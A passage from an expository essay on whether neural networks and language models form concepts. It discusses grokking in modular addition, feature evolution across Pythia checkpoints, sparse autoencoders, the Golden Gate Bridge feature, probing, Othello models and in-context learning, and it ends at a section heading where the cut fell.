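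This is a better candidate for originating a concept. Finding the members seems to require knowing which features matter, and finding the features seems to require knowing the members, but the network solves both problems together. Nobody defines the category, labels it or gives examples of its use. The trainer does supply the features, however, and the network can only group items by features it already has. (Jerry Fodor argued that learning never produces a concept the learner could not already express.)

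The group also affects what the network infers. Suppose someone teaches the network that canaries have an unfamiliar property by changing only the weights that lead from the hidden activations to that property. The formula that Saxe and colleagues derive predicts how strongly the network extends the property to other items. In the seven-property example, a network at 2*τ* extends it to salmon with a strength of 0.94 and to oaks with a strength of 0.57. By the end of training, these figures fall to 0.37 and 0.14. Children's generalisations also narrow with age, and the network's task resembles one that Carey devised for children.

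The inference is simple and based only on similarity. Saxe and colleagues list several limits of their model, including that a linear network can't bind items to roles in events, as in "dog bites man". The theory also depends on small initial weights. They found that with large initial weights, two networks could make the same predictions but represent the similarities between items differently.

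Learning does not always go from broad to narrow. The order depends on the strength of each mode, and Saxe and colleagues describe data in which the finer distinctions are stronger. They chose the usual broad-to-narrow case partly because an earlier nonlinear network had also learned to separate animals from plants before it separated individual species. That suggests the theory applies more widely, but a language model differs from these small networks in many other ways.

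### Numbers on a circle

Saxe's network forms groups at the same time as it learns its training examples. Other networks first memorise their examples and much later begin to succeed on new ones, often abruptly, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the best-known explanation in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where they reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition.

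Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. A network can memorise the answers it sees in training, but that doesn't help with pairs it hasn't seen. Nanda and colleagues found that a network they studied instead treated numbers as rotations. On a clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2.

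The network uses a clock with more numbers and represents each rotation by its sine and cosine. With *p* numbers on the circle, a number *a* becomes cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*), where *ω* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the hand turns. The identity

cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ωa*)cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*)sin(*ωb*)

lets it combine two rotations by multiplying and subtracting. It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is right.

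When there are many numbers, a single rotation barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With 113 numbers and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. With *k* = 30, the next number scores about −0.1, but some other wrong answers score highly. Adding the scores from several rotations makes the right answer stand out. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight rotations in their networks.

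Once researchers knew the method, they could look for it during training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes what they found. The network first memorised the training examples. The parts of the rotation method then formed smoothly, while the memorised answers still interfered with the network's output. Finally, weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training, removed the memorised solution. The network's performance on new sums improved sharply only at this last stage.

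The network's method for adding had been forming for some time before it appeared in the test scores, although the scores alone would suggest a sudden discovery. Nanda and colleagues showed this with restricted loss, a measure they devised to calculate how well the network would do if it used only its main rotations. The sudden change was in the balance between two solutions that were both present.

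As with Saxe's hidden categories, the trainer supplied part of the result. The correct answers already group 9 + 5 with 11 + 3, because both make 2. But the trainer didn't specify that the numbers should be arranged in a circle, and this arrangement lets the network handle sums that were not in its training examples. The case for calling the circle a concept of number is still weak, since the network uses it only for this kind of addition.

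### What later work changed

Nanda and colleagues explained how the finished network adds and traced how its method developed, but they did not explain why training finds rotations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses this question in a simpler two-layer network. It attributes the rotations to statistics of the training examples, which determine the largest terms in the gradient and so favour particular frequencies. Similarly, in Saxe's account, the statistics of the table determine which distinctions grow first.

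*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides training after memorisation into two stages, during which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the rotations. The sequence also occurs outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and similar periodic features in a diffusion model that added numbers shown as images.

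But grokking is not always equally abrupt. The transformers in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) added two to five numbers, and grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also describes earlier findings that networks learned different mechanisms for the same task under different training settings, though it proposes one abstract method that would cover them.

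*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed this apparent messiness to the earlier analysis, which measured frequencies along the numbers in their ordinary order. That order suits addition but not multiplication.

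A small case shows what they missed. If we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. So if we arrange the numbers in the order of these powers, multiplication becomes addition round a circle. In that order, the network's representation involved only a few frequencies. The same weights had looked disorganised under one description and orderly under another, as we might expect from the theorem about maps that Sutter and colleagues proved.

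### Features in the Pythia models

Language models learn from text that nobody has laid out in a table, and for most of what they learn we don't know the right description in advance. But researchers have tracked features through the checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of the Pythia models. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that responds to one property or thing. (Whether a feature is a concept is a further question.)

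The direction that represents a feature can change during training, so a direction found at one checkpoint may be meaningless at the next. To track features despite this, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a separate network called a crosscoder. It takes the activations that a piece of text produces at many checkpoints and describes them with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint. If that vector's length is near zero, the feature is hardly present in the model at that stage.

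They applied this to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with about 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most features that arose in training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models were mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and their loss came close to the lowest value those statistics alone allow.

Ge and colleagues found that some features appeared abruptly and others built up gradually. Features that responded to the previous token arose between around training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that detected a repeated sequence, and so helped predict how it would continue, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only moderate (0.31) and was calculated from another language model's ratings of 100 features.

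The measure of a feature's strength seems sound. When Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect the same features at each checkpoint, the probes made fewer errors where the crosscoder assigned greater strength. However, some features were already present at step 0, when the weights were random, so finding a feature in a trained model doesn't show that the model learned it.

### From "-ans" to people

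Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used the same kind of tool to study a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. They compared checkpoints of the one-billion-weight Pythia model after it had read 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, the model's accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent.

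They also estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer. This could be measured directly by setting the feature to zero and seeing how far the model's preference shifts from the correct verb to the wrong one, but to save time they approximated the shift from gradients. They then calculated how each feature's influence was divided among the checkpoints. For example, a feature with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens had hardly any influence at first and the most at the middle checkpoint.

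Those figures are for a feature that responded to plural nouns for human beings, such as "people", "students" and "bloggers". The features that mattered most at 1 billion tokens were narrower. One detected the letters "-ans", as in "vans", and another detected "-ists". A third detected "man", usually as a noun but sometimes as part of "manned". By 286 billion tokens, there were influential features for prepositions and for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions".

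This looks like progress from grouping by spelling to grouping by meaning or grammar. "Students" and "people" have little spelling in common, so a feature that responds to both is responding to more than spelling. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar change in BLOOM, a language model trained on many languages. Some of its early features responded to just one language, while others came to respond across languages, including one for bosses that was active for words such as the English "chief", the Spanish "jefe" and the Portuguese "chefe".

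Bayazit and colleagues named these features by reading the text that activated them most strongly, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. Their gradient method doesn't guarantee that a feature caused the behaviour, so they also removed features and measured the effect on the task. Even so, features with clear descriptions are easier to report than the many early ones that made no sense to a human reader.

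The timings in the two Pythia studies are closer than their different units make them appear. Training covered 286 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, or 2 million tokens a step, so step 1,000 falls at about 2 billion tokens. This is between the 1-billion-token and 4-billion-token checkpoints, where Bayazit and colleagues saw the shift away from single-token detectors.

The direction of the shift seems to contradict Saxe and colleagues, whose network learned broad distinctions before narrow ones. Both results may arise because networks learn the strongest regularities first. In a table of living things, those are the differences between large groups, whereas in text, the identity of individual tokens and their neighbours gives the easiest improvement in prediction. Saxe's network also receives each item ready-made, while a language model has to work out from tokens what the items are. This explanation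 is a guess, because neither Pythia study measured the strength of these regularities in Saxe's sense.

### Is the sudden change only in the measure?

If concepts form abruptly, a physical account could identify when each one formed. Graphs of a model's abilities during training often show abrupt rises, but the choice of measure can produce them. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and gives no partial credit. If the model gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it completes about 11 per cent of the answers. At 95 per cent per token, it completes about 60 per cent. A modest improvement on each token therefore produces a large rise in the score on whole answers.

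Even a true sigmoid can make continuous growth look like a sudden change. The growth follows the same equation before, during and after the visible rise. In our example, the mode that separates the canary from the salmon takes about 2.2*τ* to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its strength. If the starting weights had a thousandth of the effect, the wait before this rise would roughly double, but the rise would last just as long. Saxe and colleagues say that a transition can be arbitrarily sharp, meaning sharp compared with the wait.

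In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to determine when such changes happen. They followed 12 properties of text, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They trained a probe to predict each property from the activations. Since a probe can do well just by memorising words, they then trained a second probe on random labels and subtracted its score from the first probe's.

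Wang and colleagues' other measure, Concept Energy, concerns what training was acting on at the time. For each token, they calculated how the loss would change if the activations changed slightly. They then measured what share of this sensitivity lay along the directions that the probe used. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, ten directions chosen at random would account for about 1 per cent. If the probe's ten directions account for 4 per cent, that is four times the share expected by chance, or two doublings, so the score is 2. Concept Energy is this score minus the score for the random-label probe.

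The first peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But almost half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated, that point came before the probe's improvement for only four properties in each model, at about the same time for five, and later for three. So the claim that training acts on a concept before a probe can detect it depends heavily on which point we use.

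They also compared these times with behaviour, again using subject-verb agreement. In the smaller model, the probe for whether the next verb would be singular or plural improved fastest at around step 300. Concept Energy peaked at around step 360, too close to step 300 to treat the two as different times. The model's own accuracy on agreement rose fastest at around step 1,400.

The probe's early progress may have relied on the last word before the verb instead of on the number of the subject. A simple method that looked only at that word got 85 per cent of the cases right, and the probe did not reach 93 per cent until about step 1,000. Wang and colleagues also warn that neither Concept Energy nor a successful probe shows that the model uses a piece of information. These results therefore do not establish that the model had a concept of number at step 300 and began to use it at step 1,400.

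Testing which inner states a model uses does not identify a single set either. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven language models into components at eight checkpoints, then reduced or removed as many as they could. They had to keep a median of 73 per cent of the components to reconstruct the activations, counting partly kept ones in proportion, but only 6.6 per cent to preserve the model's predictions, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. Much of what a probe might find in the activations could therefore be irrelevant to the model's predictions.

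The transitions are still real. The transformer that learned modular addition went from failing on new sums to succeeding, and changes in its weights explain why. But the rotations had been forming for some time before they came to control the network's answers, which is when its test scores jumped. On an account such as Brandom's or Shea's, where a concept has to contribute to further thought, there is a good case that the network acquired whatever it acquired at that later moment. Someone who follows Quilty-Dunn in separating the representation from the ability to use it would choose an earlier date.

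## Do the features found in language models count as concepts?

The one-billion-weight Pythia model acquired a feature that responded to "people", "students" and "bloggers" while it was learning to make verbs agree with their subjects. Responding to these words is not enough to make the feature the model's concept of people. A feature is only a direction in the space of activations, and it can respond to the right words without doing anything else a concept does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a wider dispute between people who credit language models with humanlike cognitive capacities and people who see only shallow pattern matching. Features matter to that dispute because researchers can locate, measure and change them.

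Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a model and for the property outside it, such as positive sentiment, that the inner thing responds to. Philosophers call the inner thing the vehicle of a representation, and what it represents the content. Researchers have found many candidate vehicles, but they need further argument to show what any of them represents and whether that makes it a concept.

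### Overlapping directions

The search for features usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes properties as directions in the space of its activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for "furry" is (0.6, 0.8). To find how far a set of activations lies along this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. Activations of (3, 4) score 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while activations of (4, −3) score 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A layer can use its weights to calculate such a score in a single step.

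Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that a high score may mean more redness, since redness comes in degrees. But nothing can be more or less the Golden Gate Bridge, so there the score measures something like how strongly the text involves the bridge.

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model has to represent far more than 1,000 things. The leading explanation of how it does this is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The simplest case is three directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, leaves 1,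 0 and 0, so the overlap causes no error. If the first two are active together, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features have half their true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every score is zero.

Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. This is usually true of text, since a passage about the Eiffel Tower rarely needs anything about quantum physics. Larger spaces also have much more room. For any fixed amount of overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. (Beckmann and Queloz call superposition a useful working hypothesis that researchers may yet disprove.)

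If features overlap, a single neuron contributes to many of them, and nobody can find them by inspecting neurons one at a time. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It takes a layer's activations *x* and turns them into a much longer list *f*, from which it tries to reconstruct *x*:

*f* = max(0, *Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

Here *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are the autoencoder's own weights, and training adjusts them to reduce

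‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the long list, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one token. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the original layer, and researchers name the entry by reading the texts that activate it most.

The penalty can distort the result. In the three-direction example, when the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activations lie midway between their directions, at a distance of 1 from the centre. The autoencoder can represent that point with two entries of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*, or with one entry of 1 for a new direction pointing at it, for a penalty of *λ*. If the two features often occur together, training favours the single entry. An autoencoder could therefore learn a feature for red triangles from a network that handles "red" and "triangle" separately.

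Researchers also find finer or coarser features depending on how they set up the autoencoder. Williams and colleagues say nobody has a principled way to choose between the resulting lists, though they doubt that there has to be one correct list. Either way, we can't count a model's concepts by counting the features an autoencoder finds.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz use this feature as their main example in arguing that language models have a form of "conceptual understanding".

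Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. A model's training text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, and as an orange bridge across a strait, in many languages. If the model handled each description separately, it would have to learn what tends to follow each one. If all of them produce the same internal state, what the model learns from one description helps it with the rest. Training for prediction therefore favours a unifying state. Beckmann and Queloz argue that if a model has and uses such a state, the state does for the model part of what a concept does for a person.

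They call this a functional analogue of human conceptual understanding, but think models differ from people in relying on many mixed mechanisms at once. Because the bridge is a single object, the "instances" that this concept groups are the bridge's appearances and descriptions, not members of a category.

Templeton and colleagues first showed that the feature was active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", for text in several languages, and for photographs. Other features have a similar range. Tarng and colleagues (2025) described a feature for eyes that responded to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes.

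A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to all those descriptions of the Golden Gate. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked what else activated the feature. It responded weakly to similar bridges and to other sights in San Francisco, but reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence, although it shows only that the feature's activity correlates with the bridge.

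The strongest evidence came from an intervention in which the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude began to steer every conversation towards the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it normally answered that it had none, but now it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and its towers. So the feature influences what Claude writes in a way that fits the name the researchers had given it.

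Ten times the normal maximum is a very unusual state, so the experiment shows what the direction can do at that strength, but not how much Claude relies on it when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found two dimensions that controlled a model's sums, yet deleting them did almost no damage. A further experiment could delete the Golden Gate feature and test whether answers about that bridge get worse while answers about the Brooklyn Bridge do not.

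### Readable states and working ones

Many claims about what language models represent rest on probes instead of interventions. A simple probe learns a direction *w* and a number *b*, then classifies a property as present if *w*·*x* + *b* is above zero, where *x* is the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. But Wang and colleagues warned that this doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is a separate network.

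Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If one person can follow the clues, it doesn't mean that another can, since the first may be cleverer. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, similarly warns that complex probes may find features that the network never uses. A simple probe reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that representations become readable before they become causal.

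A probe may also detect something other than what its designers intended. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well on the original kinds of statement, but some did worse than chance on negated statements. They had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in sentences containing "not".

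Researchers have both read and changed the internal state of a model trained on Othello, a board game in which one move can flip several of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. Even when they removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. Using probes, they could identify what was on each square from the model's activations. They then altered the activations so that the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which suggests that it used those activations to choose its moves.

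A state may still matter even if intervening on it changes nothing, because networks can compensate for its loss. Yetman compares this to a house that either lightning or a kitchen fire alone would have burned down.

Yetman also proposes that an inner state represents something if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour concerning the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances.

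Information here has its technical meaning,

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

which is how much learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If half of a set of texts concern the bridge, the uncertainty about any one of them is 1 bit. A feature that always shows which texts these are carries the whole bit. One that is wrong a tenth of the time, in both kinds of text, carries about 0.53 bits, and one that fires at random carries none.

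Carrying information is easy, so the main test is whether the system exploits that information. Someone can use a map of Toronto to find her way or to soak up spilled milk, but she exploits the information it carries only when she navigates. Yetman thinks the Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to meet all four conditions.

The metal strip in a thermostat arguably meets these conditions for representation too. Its curve carries information about the temperature, the device uses that information to switch the furnace, and the room stays warm in a range of circumstances. This doesn't count against Yetman's paper, which takes no position on whether a model's representations are concepts. But steering experiments alone can't show that the Golden Gate feature is a concept and the strip isn't.

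In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies a similar condition to patterns instead of single states. In some models, words for similar colours produce similar activations, so the arrangement of activations partly mirrors the arrangement of the colours. But such resemblances can easily occur without representing anything. Slight differences in the colour of a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in her surroundings, but nobody would say that they represent it, because nothing in her brain responds to the colour of neurons. The way people use colour words also mirrors how the colours are related, so the model may be using only facts about words.

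Williams therefore asks both whether the model's processing responds to the inner pattern and whether the model's success depends on how well that pattern matches the world. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick is relevant to the first question. When a language model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector to the activations, and without it the output would be "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the output changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". In some other cases it only made the right capital more likely, and in 37 per cent it had no effect.

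### Can a feature be wrong?

It is harder to settle whether the model's success depends on the world. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people usually write. To say whether it has made a mistake, we need to know whether it is supposed to give the actual capital or predict what people write.

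Williams looks for the answer in the model's training, much as Millikan looks to evolution for the function of a heart. In pre-training, the long first stage, the loss depends only on which token came next, so predicting "Warsaw" counts as a success if people write "Warsaw". Many chatbots are then fine-tuned: people compare answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. If the raters prefer true answers, the facts about Poland help determine which inner states training keeps.

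In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also appeal to training history. In a later post about the paper, they set out two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, even if only through a long chain of causes, and training or evolution must have selected the state because it carried that information. They think language models can meet both conditions. The people who write text live in the world, so text carries information about things like bridges and elections. Fine-tuning for accuracy then keeps the states whose information helps the model answer correctly. A state selected in this way has a function in Millikan's sense, so the model can be in error when the state becomes active for the wrong thing.

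They suggest more tentatively that pre-training may sometimes be enough. A model can hardly predict legal moves well without tracking the board, so training may select states because they carry information about the board.

The argument from fine-tuning has a weak point, because raters can reward only what seems true to them. If they often approve of a confident falsehood, training will favour the states that produce it. A critic could then say that the function of those states is to please raters. Critics of Millikan raise a similar problem when they ask whether the frog's state is about flies or about small dark moving things. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that the connection between a representation and its object is the right kind of grounding to ask about, but considers the problem unsolved.

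Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune the inner states of ordinary industrial controllers until the controllers work. This comparison raises the same issue as the thermostat, and the best reply is to accept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's inner states can be about things in the world, and they explicitly deny that this would give the model a mind or an understanding of language.

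They also allow that what a model's states represent may not match any human concept, because its training was so unlike a human life. That makes errors hard to identify. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, which the researchers labelled "transit infrastructure". It also responded to wormholes. This looks like a mistake, or perhaps a metaphor, if the feature stands for transit infrastructure, but it is correct if the feature stands for anything that gets travellers from one place to another. Claude's claim to be a bridge doesn't help to establish what counts as an error either, because the researchers had forced Claude into the state that produced it.

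### Correlates, random weights and curves

A model that predicts text well is in effect compressing it, and an efficient compression will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the text. This makes it less surprising to find a feature that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz raise this objection themselves and reply that the feature does more than correlate, since changing it changes the model's output.

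That answers part of the objection, but a state can affect the output while tracking the wrong thing. Researchers found that the language model BERT relied on shared words when judging whether one sentence follows from another. By that rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The rule works well on common test sets, so an inner state that recorded shared words would have helped BERT answer correctly, and we might easily have mistaken it for a concept of logical consequence. Researchers could reveal the reliance on shared words only by choosing sentences for which the rule fails.

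A second objection is that the tools can find features that training never produced. Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found some features in Pythia models whose weights were still random. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge reports that sparse autoencoders sometimes capture statistical artefacts. One likely reason is that text already has structure. Even a network with random weights gives each token its own vector, so every occurrence of "bridge" starts as the same vector. A feature whose top twenty examples all contain that word may be weak evidence of what the model has learned.

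A similar caution applies to the Othello work, where some of the resemblance between the plotted directions and the board may come from the method. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that stand for the squares, and the plot looked rather like the board, with neighbouring squares close together. But Kenneth Li and colleagues had seen a fainter and more jumbled version of the board even with probes trained on random linear projections of the moves, which involve no trained model.

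This objection is weaker against the Golden Gate feature than against features for single words. We wouldn't expect random weights to produce one direction shared by "the colored bridge in SF", a sentence in another language and a photograph. So the variety of inputs that activate a feature matters more than how neatly they fit a label. Running the same tool on an untrained copy of the network would settle the doubt.

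It may also be wrong to look for concepts among single directions. In the first study of the Othello model, simple probes failed to distinguish squares holding black discs from those holding white, but a more complicated probe did so with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained simple probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were almost perfectly accurate.

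The arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals that product. The model did encode the board in directions, but they represented whose disc it was, while the first probes were trained to detect its colour.

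Some concepts may need more than one direction. The transformer that learned modular addition represented each number as an angle on a circle, which takes two directions to describe. A list of single directions would omit the circle or split it into parts. Such examples count against equating concepts with features in the narrow sense, but the circle is still just as much a candidate for a concept, because it can recur and affect the answer.

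### Beyond the thermostat

The best-studied features pass the test of grouping. The Golden Gate feature responds to descriptions of the bridge that share no words, and it distinguishes the bridge from others that look like it. But to count as concepts, features must also take part in something like reasoning.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features in language models count as concepts. A transformer has layers between its attention operations that process each token separately, and these layers can activate one feature in response to another. In a simplified case, a single large weight would connect the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for being in San Francisco. In a real network, the connection is a transformation of many numbers at once. Intervention experiments suggest that these layers do most of the factual recall, often at the token that names the subject, before the information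 is used at a later token. A state for San Francisco could therefore become active even if the text never mentions the city. This counts towards the requirement of inference and, to a lesser extent, the requirement that a state be used when nothing in the input directly prompts it.

Features therefore seem to meet both requirements only in part. The same layers that would link "cat" to "mammal" also link Marie Curie to physics, and nothing in the weights distinguishes links that are part of having the concept from links that are only facts about the world. Brandom could still ask whether any of these links gives the model a reason, or whether they are many wires like the one from the thermostat to the "wear a coat" sign.

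The evidence for recombination comes mainly from narrow domains. The vector that Merullo and colleagues found works with many countries, as a separate part of a thought about capitals should, but it fails with many others. The Othello model provides stronger evidence. Each of the 64 squares can be in one of three states, which gives about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements (most of which no game would reach), and researchers can change one square while leaving the rest alone. But all of these arrangements concern discs on squares, so the model's board has the same limitation as the rat's map. Evans would want the state for the Golden Gate Bridge to combine with any property or role the model can represent, and none of these experiments tests that.

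Evidence about consistency is mixed. Neuroscience News' *How AI "Brain States" Decode Reality* reports a study of how models distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Where people split evenly over which word to use, the models gave each word a probability of about 50 per cent. But a model could match people's average judgements and still contradict itself from one question to the next. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk abstract from January 2026, claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept". *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that matching feature directions to everyday mental categories is too fragile a way to decide such questions.

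A system can have a concept and fail to use it, so an odd failure doesn't prove that the concept is missing. The Othello model seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when most empty squares are legal moves and a cruder rule is good enough. The five-year-olds who heard a story about bears in clothes probably also had the biological concept of an animal but didn't use it. In a language model, researchers can test whether this explains a particular mistake by checking whether the relevant state was active when the model went wrong, and whether activating it corrects the answer.

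## Can a model form a concept during a single run?

The best-studied features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, formed during training. A run leaves the weights unchanged, so a concept that formed during a run would have to exist somewhere else in the machine. This is plausible, because someone can explain a card game invented after a chatbot's training ended and get sensible advice about which card to play.

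A model can adapt to examples during a single run, which researchers call in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as two nested loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, the model adapts its internal representations to the examples in its context.

### What changes while the weights stay fixed

Most activations last only briefly, but the machine keeps some of the numbers that attention computes. For each token, attention multiplies the activations by weights to produce three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score, then turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. It mixes the earlier tokens' values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by more weights and adds the result to the current token's activations.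 For example, if two earlier tokens have the values (2, 0) and (0, 4) and get proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture is (1.8, 0.4).

During a run, the model stores numbers called keys and values. It can use them when processing later tokens but can't revise them, so a concept that formed halfway through a text would not change how the model had stored the first half.

The text also changes, because the model adds each token it produces to its own input. A token carries far less information than the activations that produced it, but it re-enters the network at the first layer, so a conclusion the model reached only in its last layers can then affect every layer.

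### Sixteen words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a model's activations would rearrange to match a structure that appeared only in the text. In one version, they placed sixteen common words at random on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk, moving each time to the word above, below, left or right. The model received only the resulting list, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". It had to predict the next word, which was always a neighbour of the last one on the grid.

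They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. For each word, they averaged the activations over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew, the sixteen points spread out into a recognisable grid. In another version, the words were arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in the model's sixth layer, as we might expect from their ordinary meanings, but by the 26th layer they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

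To measure the fit without relying on pictures, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy. If *h*ᵢ is the average for word *i*, and we count each pair of neighbours once, it is

*E* = Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. Take three words in a row, "apple", "car" and "bird", and suppose that each average is a single number. Averages of 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of 1 + 1 = 2, while 0, 2 and 1 give 4 + 1 = 5. The first set fits the row better. (Identical averages would give an energy of zero, but the plots rule that out.)

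Park and colleagues measured accuracy by adding up the probabilities the model gave to valid next words. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise began. The fast rise began after more tokens when the grid was larger. They suggest that this change may resemble percolation, in which separate clusters suddenly join into one large network as links accumulate, though they call the analogy loose.

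The new arrangement does not always replace the old one. When an experiment put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions of the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough text, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order anyway.

Whether the model has a new concept here depends partly on the theory of concepts. Sellars and Brandom hold that a concept's content lies in its relations to other concepts, and "apple" has acquired new relations. An atomist could say the model is using an old symbol to name a place. The grid would be a better candidate than "apple" for a concept the model originated, since nobody defined or labelled it.

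### Could the model just be copying?

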